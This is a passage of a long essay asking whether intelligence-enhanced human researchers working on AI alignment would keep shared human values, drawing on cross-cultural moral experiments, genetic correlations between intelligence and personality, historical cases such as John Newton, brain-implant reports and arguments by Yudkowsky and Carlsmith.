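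This is strong evidence that no society condemns these behaviors in general, but weaker evidence that every society praises them. Only nine of the 60 societies had a paragraph on fair division, though patchy reporting may explain that. The coding rules were also generous, counting a mere mention of "family loyalty" as approval.

More importantly, the study recorded whether people thought a behavior was good, but not how good, or toward whom. Avenging a relative's death counted as helping family, so a society with blood feuds could be recorded the same way as one that left the punishment of murder to the courts. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently, with some putting family before the wider group and others doing the reverse. They also noticed that societies differed over who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people,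 so a slaveholding society could still be recorded as valuing respect for property.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, mentions utilitarian friends who think family ties have no special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. He asks whether such "quirky moral views" challenge the theory or can be set aside. They would be harder to set aside in enhanced researchers, because people who reason their way out of common moral intuitions tend to do a lot of abstract reasoning.

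Societies also differ over who is owed help. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about how far their altruism depends on their relationship to the other person. Universalists treat strangers much as they treat neighbors or members of their own group. An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Universalism* (2022), found large variation in universalism both within and between countries, almost all of it due to people's moral views about how to treat those with different relationships to them. A team deciding whom a superintelligence should serve would face much the same question.

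### Splitting money with a stranger

What people do can differ from what they praise, so economists study their behavior in games played for real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, say $100, with an anonymous partner, and neither gets anything unless the partner accepts. A purely selfish partner would accept $1, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer $1. University students usually offer between $40 and $50, and they reject offers of $20 about half the time.

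In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran the game with 564 pairs of players in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The stakes were worth at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly three-fifths. The table shows five of the groups.

| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
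| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |

No society behaved completely selfishly. The Machiguenga accepted almost every offer, though more than three-quarters were below 30%, while the Hadza often refused low offers. The Au sometimes refused even offers of more than half the money, possibly because accepting a large gift in much of New Guinea puts a person in the giver's debt.

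Offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more and where daily life better rewarded cooperation. A player's age, sex, education and wealth didn't consistently predict how they played. People seem to have brought their community's habits into the game. A Machiguenga woman who accepts 15% may be as capable of resentment as a student in Pittsburgh, but she lives in a society of largely self-sufficient families and may never have expected a stranger to share.

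### Accidents and runaway trolleys

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether 322 people in ten societies, two of them Western, judged deliberate wrongs more harshly than accidental ones. Each participant heard short stories about someone who hit a person, poisoned a village well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the character acted by accident or had a reason not to do it.

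On a five-point scale, intent multiplied the odds of a one-point harsher judgment by five overall. It mattered most in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Eastern Europe. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, which is in a region where some communities discourage speculation about other people's reasons.

Yet people in Yasawa excused a man who hit someone in self-defense, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire, and so did nearly everyone else. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a reply to the study in Cognition and Culture, points out that a concern with intentions can be universal and still show up differently from place to place. That seems right, but a Himba man who caused an accident could still be judged differently by a jury in Los Angeles than at home, and so could someone from Los Angeles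 judged by the Himba.

In another story, a man hits a weak person because he sincerely believes that toughening people up is praiseworthy, though his community disagrees. None of the ten societies treated his belief as an excuse. If enhanced researchers came to hold unusual moral views and acted on them, other people would probably still blame them, even if they were sincere.

Larger studies have found a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, and collected nearly 40 million decisions. Worldwide, visitors strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters that weighted these preferences differently.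 The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Visitors from more unequal countries were also more likely to save high-status people over low-status people.

The same website offered the classic trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone else dies. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed answers from 70,000 people. On average, 81% would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, 72% would divert it if that person's body was what stopped it, and 51% would push a large man off a bridge into its path. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied a good deal. Acceptance was lower in countries where people find it hard to replace their friends, perhaps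 because those who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy.

*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that a separate study of 45 countries found broadly consistent results. But it argues that nobody has shown the common order comes from basic features of the mind, as Awad and colleagues suggest, rather than from cultural norms. Visitors to the website also chose to take part, and about a third of those who answered the trolley problems were young, college-educated men, so the true differences between countries may be larger.

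### Is it fair to be lucky?

Many moral disagreements are partly disagreements about facts. Two people who both believe that effort deserves a reward may disagree about taxes because one thinks the poor are lazy and the other thinks they are unlucky. To find out whether people differ in their principles, researchers have to present everyone with the same facts.

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, had more than 65,000 people in 60 countries each make a real decision about whether to redistribute money between two other people. Either luck or performance had determined who got more. *Fairness across the world* (2020), an early presentation of the project, explains that the economic situation was identical in every country, so participants didn't have to guess why one person had more.

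They still disagreed, mostly about whether inequality that comes from luck is acceptable. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. Egalitarians accept neither kind, and libertarians accept both. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, but the other two had substantial support in many countries. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Norway and China were at opposite ends.

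An earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared two rich Western countries, the United States and Norway. Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. In both countries, people accepted far more inequality when it came from merit than from luck. People in both countries therefore seem to think that the cause of an inequality matters, even though they differ in how much inequality they accept.

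Adults apply such standards to children too. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway made real financial decisions about two children who had done the same task. The Shanghai and Norwegian adults differed starkly over when it was acceptable for one child to get more. An enhanced child would start learning one of these standards long before she could question it.

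### Forty years of moving apart

The World Values Survey has tracked values in 76 countries since 1981, through interviews with more than 400,000 people. By 2022, countries had moved further apart on 27 of the 40 values that interviewers asked about every time, and they diverged most over personal freedom and tolerance. The spread between countries in how justifiable people considered homosexuality more than doubled.

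In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Income alone doesn't explain such divergence. Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes in both 2000 and 2020, and both grew more accepting of homosexuality over roughly that period, but Canada changed more, so the gap between them widened.

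Neighboring countries did become more alike, and the divergence slowed in later years. The survey also covers only certain values, and countries would differ little on some others, such as whether murder is wrong. But the countries that moved furthest from the rest were mostly rich and Western. Most of the organizations promoting enhancement are based in those countries, so a team recruited there could hold values that are unusual by world standards without realizing it.

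### A slave captain's conscience

Values can also change greatly in one place. John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained English slave ships in the early 1750s. He had already undergone a religious conversion, and he held services for his crew while African captives lay chained below. He gave up the sea because of illness, not guilt. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning the trade. He recalled in it that he had felt no moral doubts as a slave trader and that no friend had ever suggested any.

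John Newton took part in the slave trade, which almost everyone now finds monstrous. Yet he had a human brain and human drives, loved his wife, and agonized about his sins, and there is no reason to think he was a psychopath. Highly intelligent people have defended slavery too. Aristotle knew that some people considered it unjust, and he argued that certain people were slaves by nature.

Historians disagree about why opinion changed, but facts played a part. Defenders of slavery told the British public that Africans were better off on the plantations, and abolitionists answered with testimony from former slaves and a diagram of captives packed into a ship's hold. But Newton had seen such holds himself, and he learned little more about the captives' suffering between 1754 and 1788.

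Argument may explain more in Newton's case. Abolitionists asked Christians how they could treat people as cargo while believing that God had made them. They were appealing to principles Newton already held and asking him to apply them to people he had left out. Having friends who opposed the slave trade must have helped too, since for years he'd had none who questioned it.

Interests mattered as well. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery once it had become less useful to British capitalism. Seymour Drescher and others replied that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Enslaved people did not need abolitionist writing to know that freedom was in their interest, and in Haiti they won it by force. When Parliament later freed the slaves in most British colonies, it still treated the owners' loss as a loss of property,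 paying them £20 million in compensation and giving nothing to the people they had enslaved.

The remaining possibility is that Newton's basic values changed, but this is hard to distinguish from a change in whom he applied them to. If he had always cared about suffering but had failed to count that of Africans, he already had the drives he needed to reach a better view. If he had cared only about the suffering of people like himself, he came to want something new.

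### Would people agree if they knew more?

Shared drives might lead to shared values once people knew enough. On this convergence view, cultures differ because they face different circumstances, believe different things about the world and haven't thought their principles through. With better information and more time to reflect, a Norwegian and a Pakistani would come to agree on most things, as Newton came to agree with the abolitionists. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal for a superintelligence's goal, from 2004, relies on something like this. He suggested that the superintelligence act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together, but only where those wishes agreed. He didn't assume they would agree about everything.

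The rival view is that the drives don't determine which morality people adopt. Everyone feels sympathy, pride and anger, but a person can build many different moralities from these and find each satisfying on reflection. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Curry and colleagues quote as an opponent, finds "amazing variation" in moral rules across cultures. On this view, more knowledge would make each culture's morality better informed and more consistent, but the moralities would still differ.

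Both views are consistent with people differing today, so that fact alone can't decide between them. One test is whether people still disagree when given the same facts, and in the 60-country fairness experiment they did. This is the best evidence here against full convergence, because it's hard to say what further fact about luck the participants were missing. A defender of convergence can reply that people bring a lifetime of assumptions to any experiment, and that spending a few minutes deciding about strangers' money involves little reflection.

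Another test is whether educated people in different countries agree more than less educated people do. *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance* (Barr and Miller, 2019) discusses a comparison of Americans and Norwegians. Highly educated Americans accepted significantly more inequality than less educated Americans, while education made no significant difference in Norway. So educated people in the two countries disagreed more than less educated people did, at least about some sources of inequality. But more educated people also tend to earn more, and people who have done well in an unequal society may have other reasons to think it fair.

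A third test is whether separate societies have independently reached the same moral conclusion. The strongest example of convergence is slavery, which every country has now outlawed and hardly anyone campaigns to bring back. But these societies weren't separate. The British navy hunted other countries' slave ships, and colonial governments and treaties spread abolition abroad. Still, force can't easily explain why people all over the world now sincerely condemn slavery. The idea that slavery is wrong seems to appeal to something most people share, once slaveholders no longer control what everyone hears.

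Professional philosophers are a useful test of whether reflection leads people to agree about morality, because they know the arguments on every side. Almost all of them think slavery is wrong, but they remain divided over whether it can be right to kill one person to save five. This suggests that reflection produces agreement on some questions but not others. People who reflect may well agree that it is wrong to treat a person as a tool, but there is much less sign that they would agree on how to weigh family against strangers, or luck against equality.

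### A team from one culture

If the convergence view is right, where enhanced researchers come from matters only moderately. A Californian team would start with Californian assumptions, but its members would be unusually good at noticing false beliefs and inconsistencies, so they should end up with values close to those a Nigerian team would reach. They would mainly need time. Newton's views took more than 30 years to change, and he also needed different people around him.

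On the rival view, enhanced Californians would become extremely good at working out what Californian values imply. They could be kind, honest and well informed, and still design a future that most Pakistanis would hate. More intelligence wouldn't correct this, because they wouldn't be making a mistake. The danger would depend on how much power they had.

A project that doesn't know which view is right could recruit from many cultures. This would be hard because polygenic scores work poorly for people whose ancestry is missing from the data, and the first customers will mostly be wealthy. Mixing cultures might also change the recruits' moral views. *Multicultural Interactions Decrease the Tendency to View Any Act as Unambiguously Wrong* reports that contact with other cultures makes people less inclined to see any act as clearly wrong. That could make a team more humble about its own customs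 or weaken the scruples that make its members trustworthy.

Recruiting widely would not correct errors that every culture currently shares. Suppose a project in London in 1750 had raised 100 brilliant children to decide the future of the world. With ordinary drives and loving homes, they would probably have grown up thinking much as Newton did. Some might have worked out by themselves that slavery was wrong, as a few Quakers already had. But anyone comparing the children's values with those of respectable Londoners would have worried most about the ones who objected to slavery.

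## Would raising intelligence change a person's values?

The case for enhanced researchers assumes that raising a person's intelligence doesn't change her motives. But some of the genes that affect intelligence may also affect motives. Greater intelligence may also itself change what people care about, in which case even a method that directly altered only intelligence would change their motives.

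### A small correlation and a large change

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. The genetic correlation between two traits, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much the variants that raise one tend to raise or lower the other. If every variant affected intelligence and vanity equally strongly, a genetic correlation of 0.1 would mean that 55% of the variants that raise intelligence also raise vanity, while 45% lower it. An editor who made 500 intelligence-raising changes would then make about 275 that raise vanity and 225 that lower it, a net 50 changes towards more vanity.

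The expected shift in a second trait is its genetic correlation with intelligence times the shift in intelligence. Both shifts are measured in genetic SDs, the standard deviations the traits would have if people differed only in their genes. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) uses similar arithmetic to model changed environments. If variants' effects in a future environment had a correlation of 0.5 with their effects today, edits would produce half the predicted change.

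In an invented example, editing raises intelligence by 7 genetic SDs, and intelligence has a genetic correlation of 0.1 with a second trait that is 50% heritable. The second trait rises by 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 genetic SDs. Since genes account for half of its variance, one genetic SD is √0.5, or about 0.71, of an ordinary SD, so the rise is about 0.5 ordinary SDs.

If 1.2% of people are at a harmful extreme of this trait, and the trait follows a bell curve, that extreme begins 2.26 SDs above the mean. For the enhanced group, it begins only 1.76 SDs above their mean, so 3.9% of them are beyond it. If the correlation were −0.1 instead, the share would fall to 0.3%. Smaller gains have smaller side effects, as the table shows. The table uses a heritability of 70% for IQ, which makes a genetic SD about 12.5 points.

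| Rise in intelligence | IQ points | Share at the harmful extreme, correlation 0.1 | Share, correlation −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Best of ten embryos, by the seller's figures | 7 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Benson-Tilsen's estimate for germline methods | 50 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 7 genetic SDs | 88 | 3.9% | 0.3% |

If the extreme were psychopathy, the chance that a randomly chosen team of 100 included a psychopath would rise from 70% to 98% in the worst case, or fall to about 26% in the best.

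The calculation makes five assumptions, any of which could be false. It assumes that the effects of variants simply add up, however many an editor changes, and that the enhanced group varies as much as everyone else. It also assumes that the chosen variants are typical of those that affect intelligence, that they cause the correlation, and that the children grow up in ordinary surroundings.

### Patient, cautious and less agreeable

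In *Investigating the genetic architecture of non-cognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*, Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021) separated two kinds of genetic influence on how long people stay in education. They took the variants associated with education among 1.1 million people and subtracted the part that cognitive test scores could explain. The remainder, which they call non-cognitive skills (such as motivation and self-control), accounted for 57% of the genetic variance in education.

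| Trait | Genetic correlation with cognitive performance | Genetic correlation with non-cognitive skills |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of risk | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| Agreeableness (being polite and compassionate) | between −0.12 and −0.25 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | between −0.12 and −0.25 | 0.13 |
| ADHD | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.22 | 0.26 |
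| Bipolar disorder | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The genetic variants that raise test scores tend to be associated with patience, caution and less schizophrenia, but also with lower agreeableness and conscientiousness. The non-cognitive variants are associated with higher agreeableness and more mental illness. Citing these mixed associations, Paige Harden, one of the researchers, warned against sorting variants into good and bad in Columbia Public Health's *Noncognitive Skills—Distinct from Cognitive Abilities—Are Important to Success*.

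The side effects would therefore depend on what a clinic selected for. A score trained on years of education, which researchers have recorded for far more people than IQ, would pick up both kinds of variant. The two kinds are also hard to separate. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that Demange and colleagues subtracted performance on a single short test, which probably missed part of intelligence. Their "non-cognitive skills" still have a genetic correlation of 0.31 with childhood IQ.

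Even different cognitive abilities have different side effects. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* reports that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder have negative genetic correlations with fluid ability (solving new problems) but positive ones with crystallized ability (accumulated knowledge). *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* found that the factor shared by seven cognitive tests has genetic correlations of −0.39 with schizophrenia, −0.25 with bipolar disorder and −0.12 with conscientiousness.

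Agreeableness matters most here because it includes compassion. If its true correlation with intelligence is −0.12 and it is 40% heritable, raising intelligence by 7 genetic SDs would lower agreeableness by about half an SD, making the average enhanced person less agreeable than about 70% of the population. That is well within the ordinary range, and agreeableness also includes going along with other people, which an alignment project might not want too much of. The shift is still in the wrong direction, though, because agreeableness is the trait closest to kindness.

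By contrast, *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (2022) found a genetic correlation of −0.40 between antisocial behavior and intelligence. Taken literally, and assuming 50% heritability, this implies that enhancement would cut the share of people at the harmful extreme from 1.2% to about one in 90,000. That estimate is unreliable because much antisocial behavior goes with school failure and lack of money. People with an IQ of 130 have usually avoided both already, so making them more intelligent wouldn't reduce antisocial behavior by removing those problems.

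### When the correlation isn't in the genes

A genetic correlation can arise without any variant affecting both traits, in which case editing the variants for one trait wouldn't change the other. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* found that intelligent people tend to have tall partners (a correlation of 0.18 for women and 0.11 for men). Their children may inherit height variants from one parent and intelligence variants from the other, so the two kinds end up in the same people.

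Researchers can remove most of this confusion by comparing close relatives, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child gets. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) found that 22 genetic correlations changed with this method. The correlation between education and body mass index shrank from −0.29 to −0.07. Correlations with education generally got weaker, so the figures for non-cognitive skills may be too large.

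The figures for cognitive performance look more reliable. Tan and colleagues found that common variants accounted for about 19% of the variance in cognitive performance by either method, whereas the figure for education fell from 14% to 7%. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) found that family environment hardly distorts the genetic results for personality, and that people seldom choose partners with similar personalities. This makes the result for agreeableness harder to dismiss, though that result still needs testing within families.

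But intelligence and agreeableness are almost unrelated in people today. *Personality Genomics* notes that genetic correlations often match the ones we observe between people, but many don't. One possible explanation is that the variants make people slightly less agreeable, while the comfortable lives that intelligent people often lead make them slightly more so. An enhanced child with a difficult life might then get the first effect without the second.

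### Predictions about people who don't exist

All these correlations come from ordinary people, and nobody knows how far beyond the ordinary range they hold. Visscher and colleagues calculate that changing only five variants would lower a person's LDL cholesterol by about 5 SDs, but they don't expect real results to match their model that closely. A variant can have different effects in different cells and at different ages, and untested combinations may disrupt development. Some chosen variants will also turn out not to affect intelligence themselves, but only to sit near variants that do. Editing them wouldn't change intelligence but might affect something else.

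Encouragingly, most genetic effects in humans seem to add up, without depending much on a person's other genes. But harmful interactions between two rare variants with large effects might not show up in the data, because hardly anyone carries both.

Visscher and colleagues suggest, as one safeguard, allowing only combinations of variants that already occur in somebody. About one person in two billion has all ten of the protective variants against Alzheimer's disease in their model, so a few such people may be alive now. The same safeguard would exclude Benson-Tilsen's goal of intelligence 7 SDs above the mean, which probably nobody has reached. They also warn that future people with radically different psychologies might develop very different values from ours.

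Evolution provides another reason to expect hidden drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen discusses what he calls Algernon's law in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. If evolution could have made people more intelligent but didn't, the change probably had some disadvantage for reproduction. That disadvantage might no longer matter. For example, a brain that burned more energy would have been a serious burden in a famine but is a trivial one when food is plentiful. But the disadvantage might also have been a change in what people cared about. A woman who found ideas so absorbing that she neglected her friends and children would have left fewer descendants, and a project that bred for her kind of brain could produce people who share her priorities.

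### Do more intelligent people behave better?

Raising intelligence might change a person's values even if no genetic variant affected both. Economists have tested whether more intelligent people cooperate more, using repeated games in which each player can gain by betraying the other. Eugenio Proto and colleagues (2019) sorted students into groups by intelligence. The more intelligent groups learned to cooperate much more, but mainly when players who betrayed a partner would lose more in later rounds than they gained immediately. Groups of more agreeable students also cooperated more, but only for a while.

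Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) had about 1,000 trainee truck drivers play a similar game once. Those with higher cognitive scores predicted other players' choices better and distinguished more sharply between partners who had been generous to them and those who hadn't. Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries. People who thought they were good at mathematics reported more altruism and trust, and also more willingness to take revenge.

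So intelligent people are good at cooperating when it benefits them. This is reassuring in an ordinary colleague, but a person who cooperates because she has worked out that it benefits her may stop when it no longer does.

More intelligent people also commit less crime, or at least get fewer convictions. Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) found this for violent crime among 700,000 Swedish men. The relationship was considerably weaker in comparisons of full brothers, so family background explains much of it, but not all. Part of what remains may not be an effect of intelligence. For example, if only one of two brothers has lead poisoning, it lowers both his IQ and his self-control.

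People with higher IQs tend to do better on tests of moral reasoning. These tests score the reasons people give for a decision, not what they do. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) compared American professors' moral opinions with their behavior. Sixty percent of the professors who specialized in ethics thought it was morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy. This suggests that thinking hard about the question changed the ethicists' opinions much more than their eating habits.

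Intelligence can also help people defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2013) showed Americans figures about whether a gun ban had reduced crime. Those who were best with numbers disagreed most along political lines, apparently because they looked harder for a flaw when the figures seemed to contradict them. Attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results. If it holds, it counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that smarter people would catch their own rationalizations.

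A very intelligent person can serve a terrible cause. Before the main Nuremberg trial, the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the Nazi leaders an IQ test, and their average score was about 128. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported more than 100,000 Jews, scored 141. Intelligence didn't stop these men from serving the Nazi regime. Their scores don't suggest that it made them Nazis either, because successful politicians, officers and officials could be expected to score high.

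### What gifted children came to want

The psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children in 1921, most with IQs of at least 135. They mostly grew up to be healthy, prosperous and law-abiding. But Terman had relied on teachers to nominate many of them, which favored well-behaved children from comfortable homes, and he helped some with their careers.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the 1970s, selected 13-year-olds by test scores. Four decades later, David Lubinski and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,650 participants who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. Many had become professors, executives or lawyers. On average, the men cared more than the women about a high income and making an impact, and the women cared more about having time for friends and their communities. Most people would find these priorities familiar.

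Neither study found that very high intelligence had made people want unusual things. This is probably the best direct evidence that enhanced people with IQs of around 140 or 150 would still have human concerns. It is much weaker evidence that they would have good character, since researchers mostly asked participants about careers, health and satisfaction. Each study included at most a handful of people with IQs near 180, and no participant had grown up knowing that a clinic had raised their intelligence.

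### Benson-Tilsen against his own project

One danger Benson-Tilsen lists in *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. She would be a disaster unless she also gained an adult's self-control. Alignment research needs patience, humility and a willingness to find flaws in one's own ideas, which he thinks are less tied to IQ than technical problem-solving is. A clinic can only select for traits it can measure, and as one commenter complains, nobody has a test for wisdom.

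The genetic evidence makes the analogy look a little too gloomy. The variants that raise test scores also tend to go with patience and caution, so an enhanced child would probably gain some self-control along with her strength. But neither is the same as wisdom. Another commenter points out that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. If intelligence made people good at seeing what matters most, the commenter would expect more of them to. (That assumes the commenter is right about what matters most.)

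He also worries about who would use the technology first. While it is new and controversial, it will appeal most to people who ignore other people's reservations. Such parents might be overconfident, hostile to regulation, or inclined to enlist their children in their own causes. Their children could acquire these attitudes through both genes and upbringing, even if enhancement itself had no side effects. Persecution could also make the children more antisocial, and being the cleverest people around could make them overconfident about when it is acceptable to break rules. The problem should shrink if enhancement becomes as routine as IVF, which shocked many people in 1978, but the people working on alignment would come from the first generation.

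He also worries that society would be bad at guiding enhanced people because it has no experience with them. Parents, teachers and friends have learned how to pass on values to ordinary children, but an enhanced child might need different arguments or different company. She might also see how the world is run and conclude that it needs a reckless shake-up. If the early users formed a close community, they might all make the same mistakes, since fewer of them would think differently enough to notice.

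Each of these worries is about a person whose motives are still ordinary human ones, but whose abilities have outgrown the habits and relationships that normally keep those motives in check.

### Could people hold their own values steady?

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful. It argues that people can observe their own thinking and use what they notice to influence how their values change. Greater intelligence would improve this skill, particularly in someone who also understood the brain, so enhanced people's values might be more stable than ours. Ordinary people have a poor record at this, but that doesn't prove much because few have seriously tried.

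The essay acknowledges that people with depression often want to enjoy the things they used to enjoy, know exactly what has changed, and still can't change it back. It argues that most traps an altered mind might fall into would be crippling, which would at least make the person less dangerous. The worrying traps leave a person fully capable, and the essay gives the example of having less empathy for outsiders.

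One commenter on the essay suggests changing small parts one at a time and keeping an earlier version of oneself, with the power to undo any change. A brain emulation could do this because it can be copied, but a person could not. The commenter compares staying committed to humanity with staying in love while both partners grow. The comparison fails because an enhanced person would grow alone and would have to go on caring about people who could no longer keep up with her.

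People also know their own views less reliably than they think. Lars Hall and colleagues (2012) asked 160 people for their views on moral statements, then secretly reversed some of the statements. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. People who can't always tell when somebody has swapped their opinions may not notice those opinions drifting over 20 years. Greater intelligence might help them notice, or it might only make them better at justifying the new opinions.

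### Different methods, different risks

An adult who undergoes enhancement can compare her values before and after, and so can her friends. This isn't possible for a child whose parents chose or edited her as an embryo, because she had no values before the enhancement. If it made her less compassionate, nobody could know what she would have been like otherwise, so researchers could only detect the change by comparing many enhanced children with their siblings.

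Benson-Tilsen gives another reason for ranking brain emulation as the method most likely to distort values. Scientists know a fair amount about what neurons do within a second, but little about the slower processes, lasting more than about five seconds, that thinking depends on. An emulation might therefore hold a sensible conversation but lack whatever makes affection last for years. Its builders would also have no good standard to test each part against. Since the emulation wouldn't need to fit inside a skull, they could enlarge it far beyond the size of any human brain before anyone noticed the mistake.

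Some proposals for adults would change how they learn. Benson-Tilsen raises the possibility of using signaling molecules, which switch whole networks of genes on or off, to give adults back a child's ability to learn. He admits that nobody knows what harm this might do. If the treatment also reopened whatever process first formed a person's values, she might learn new values from the people around her.

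There is already some experience with brain implants, because surgeons use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease and other conditions. They place electrodes far below the cortex and deliver a steady current. In 1999, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with no history of depression who began to weep and say she no longer wanted to live within seconds of doctors switching on one electrode contact. She recovered less than two minutes after they switched it off. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man being treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music. The passion faded whenever his stimulator ran down. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* mentions a more alarming case, a woman with epilepsy who neglected her obligations so that she could keep pressing a button that stimulated an erotic circuit.

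These are unusual cases, and Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also change people's moods and impulses. The electrodes reach the deep structures most involved in motivation, whereas enhancement implants would mainly connect areas of the cortex. But a few contacts in the wrong place can almost immediately change what a person wants, and an enhancement implant might need more than a million contacts. The patients' intelligence and memories stayed much the same, so a test of ability wouldn't have revealed the change.

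Implants do have the advantage that doctors can turn them off. In the Netherlands, stimulation from an implant relieved a 62-year-old man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Without it he was bedridden but thought clearly. His doctors switched it off and asked him which he preferred, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. An enhancement project could likewise switch off its researchers' implants from time to time and ask whether they still agreed with what they had been doing.

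## Would shared values hold if enhanced researchers gained great power?

Even if enhancement left a researcher's motives unchanged, she might have far more power than anyone with those motives has had before. Two neighbors can disagree about God, taxes and children and still get along for decades, because neither can do much to the other and both want a quiet street. If one of them could redesign the world, the other would want their values to match much more closely.

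### How alike is alike enough?

Yudkowsky thinks a powerful agent with nearly the right goals could still produce a worthless future. If it shared every human value except a dislike of boredom, it might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. If it didn't care whether people's experiences were real, it might put everyone in a pleasant simulation.

Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks why this reasoning wouldn't count against most humans too. Some of his friends would be happy with the repetition or the simulation. If they still felt that way after careful reflection, their ideal future would be as worthless to Yudkowsky as one full of paperclips, the standard example of a pointless AI goal.

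Two moral standards can agree about ordinary choices and disagree completely about extreme ones. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian wants only to reduce suffering. They might support all the same hospitals, but with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with happiness and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith notes that such people can have much more in common than their brains, including the blogs they read.

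This doesn't follow merely from the two standards being slightly different. Suppose two people score a million possible futures, and their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. The first person's favorite will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by her own standard and, on average, 4.4 by the other person's, so he loses very little by letting her choose. He has reason to worry only if the correlation collapses among extreme futures. If it fell to zero, her favorite would be no better for him, on average, than one chosen at random. Carlsmith says the argument needs a much better account of when and why this happens.

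He also cites an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples each remove a whole value, which is like removing the nose from a face. Programs that learn to generate faces make mistakes, but they rarely leave out the nose. Most differences between people are probably more like slightly different noses, although the negative utilitarian has left something out.

Selfishness causes a simpler problem. Bob and Sally each want comfort and status for themselves, so their goals could conflict even if their motivations worked in exactly the same way. However similar their brains were, Sally could not safely give Bob unlimited power.

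Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future, or even trust herself after a book or indigestion has slightly changed her. Carlsmith doesn't accept this. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than an AI that maximizes paperclips, and that much of the danger comes from the assumption that a single agent rules the universe. Checks and balances have so far kept people from gaining total power, so we haven't found out what each of them would do with it. One commenter adds that if powerful strangers with different values were always bad for us, we should regret ordinary population growth, which hardly anyone does on those grounds. That comparison is limited, though, because no newborn has so far been able to overpower everyone else.

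### Reflection, compromise and a narrower job

The differences would matter less if people's values converged as they thought harder. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and the 60-country fairness experiment counts against full convergence. Yudkowsky himself points out that reality corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct goals in the same way. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a jumble of conflicting impulses, which could settle unpredictably as the AI reflects on them. Carlsmith replies that human minds are jumbled too. An enhanced researcher could reflect on her impulses much more than anyone before her, so her values might end up further from other people's.

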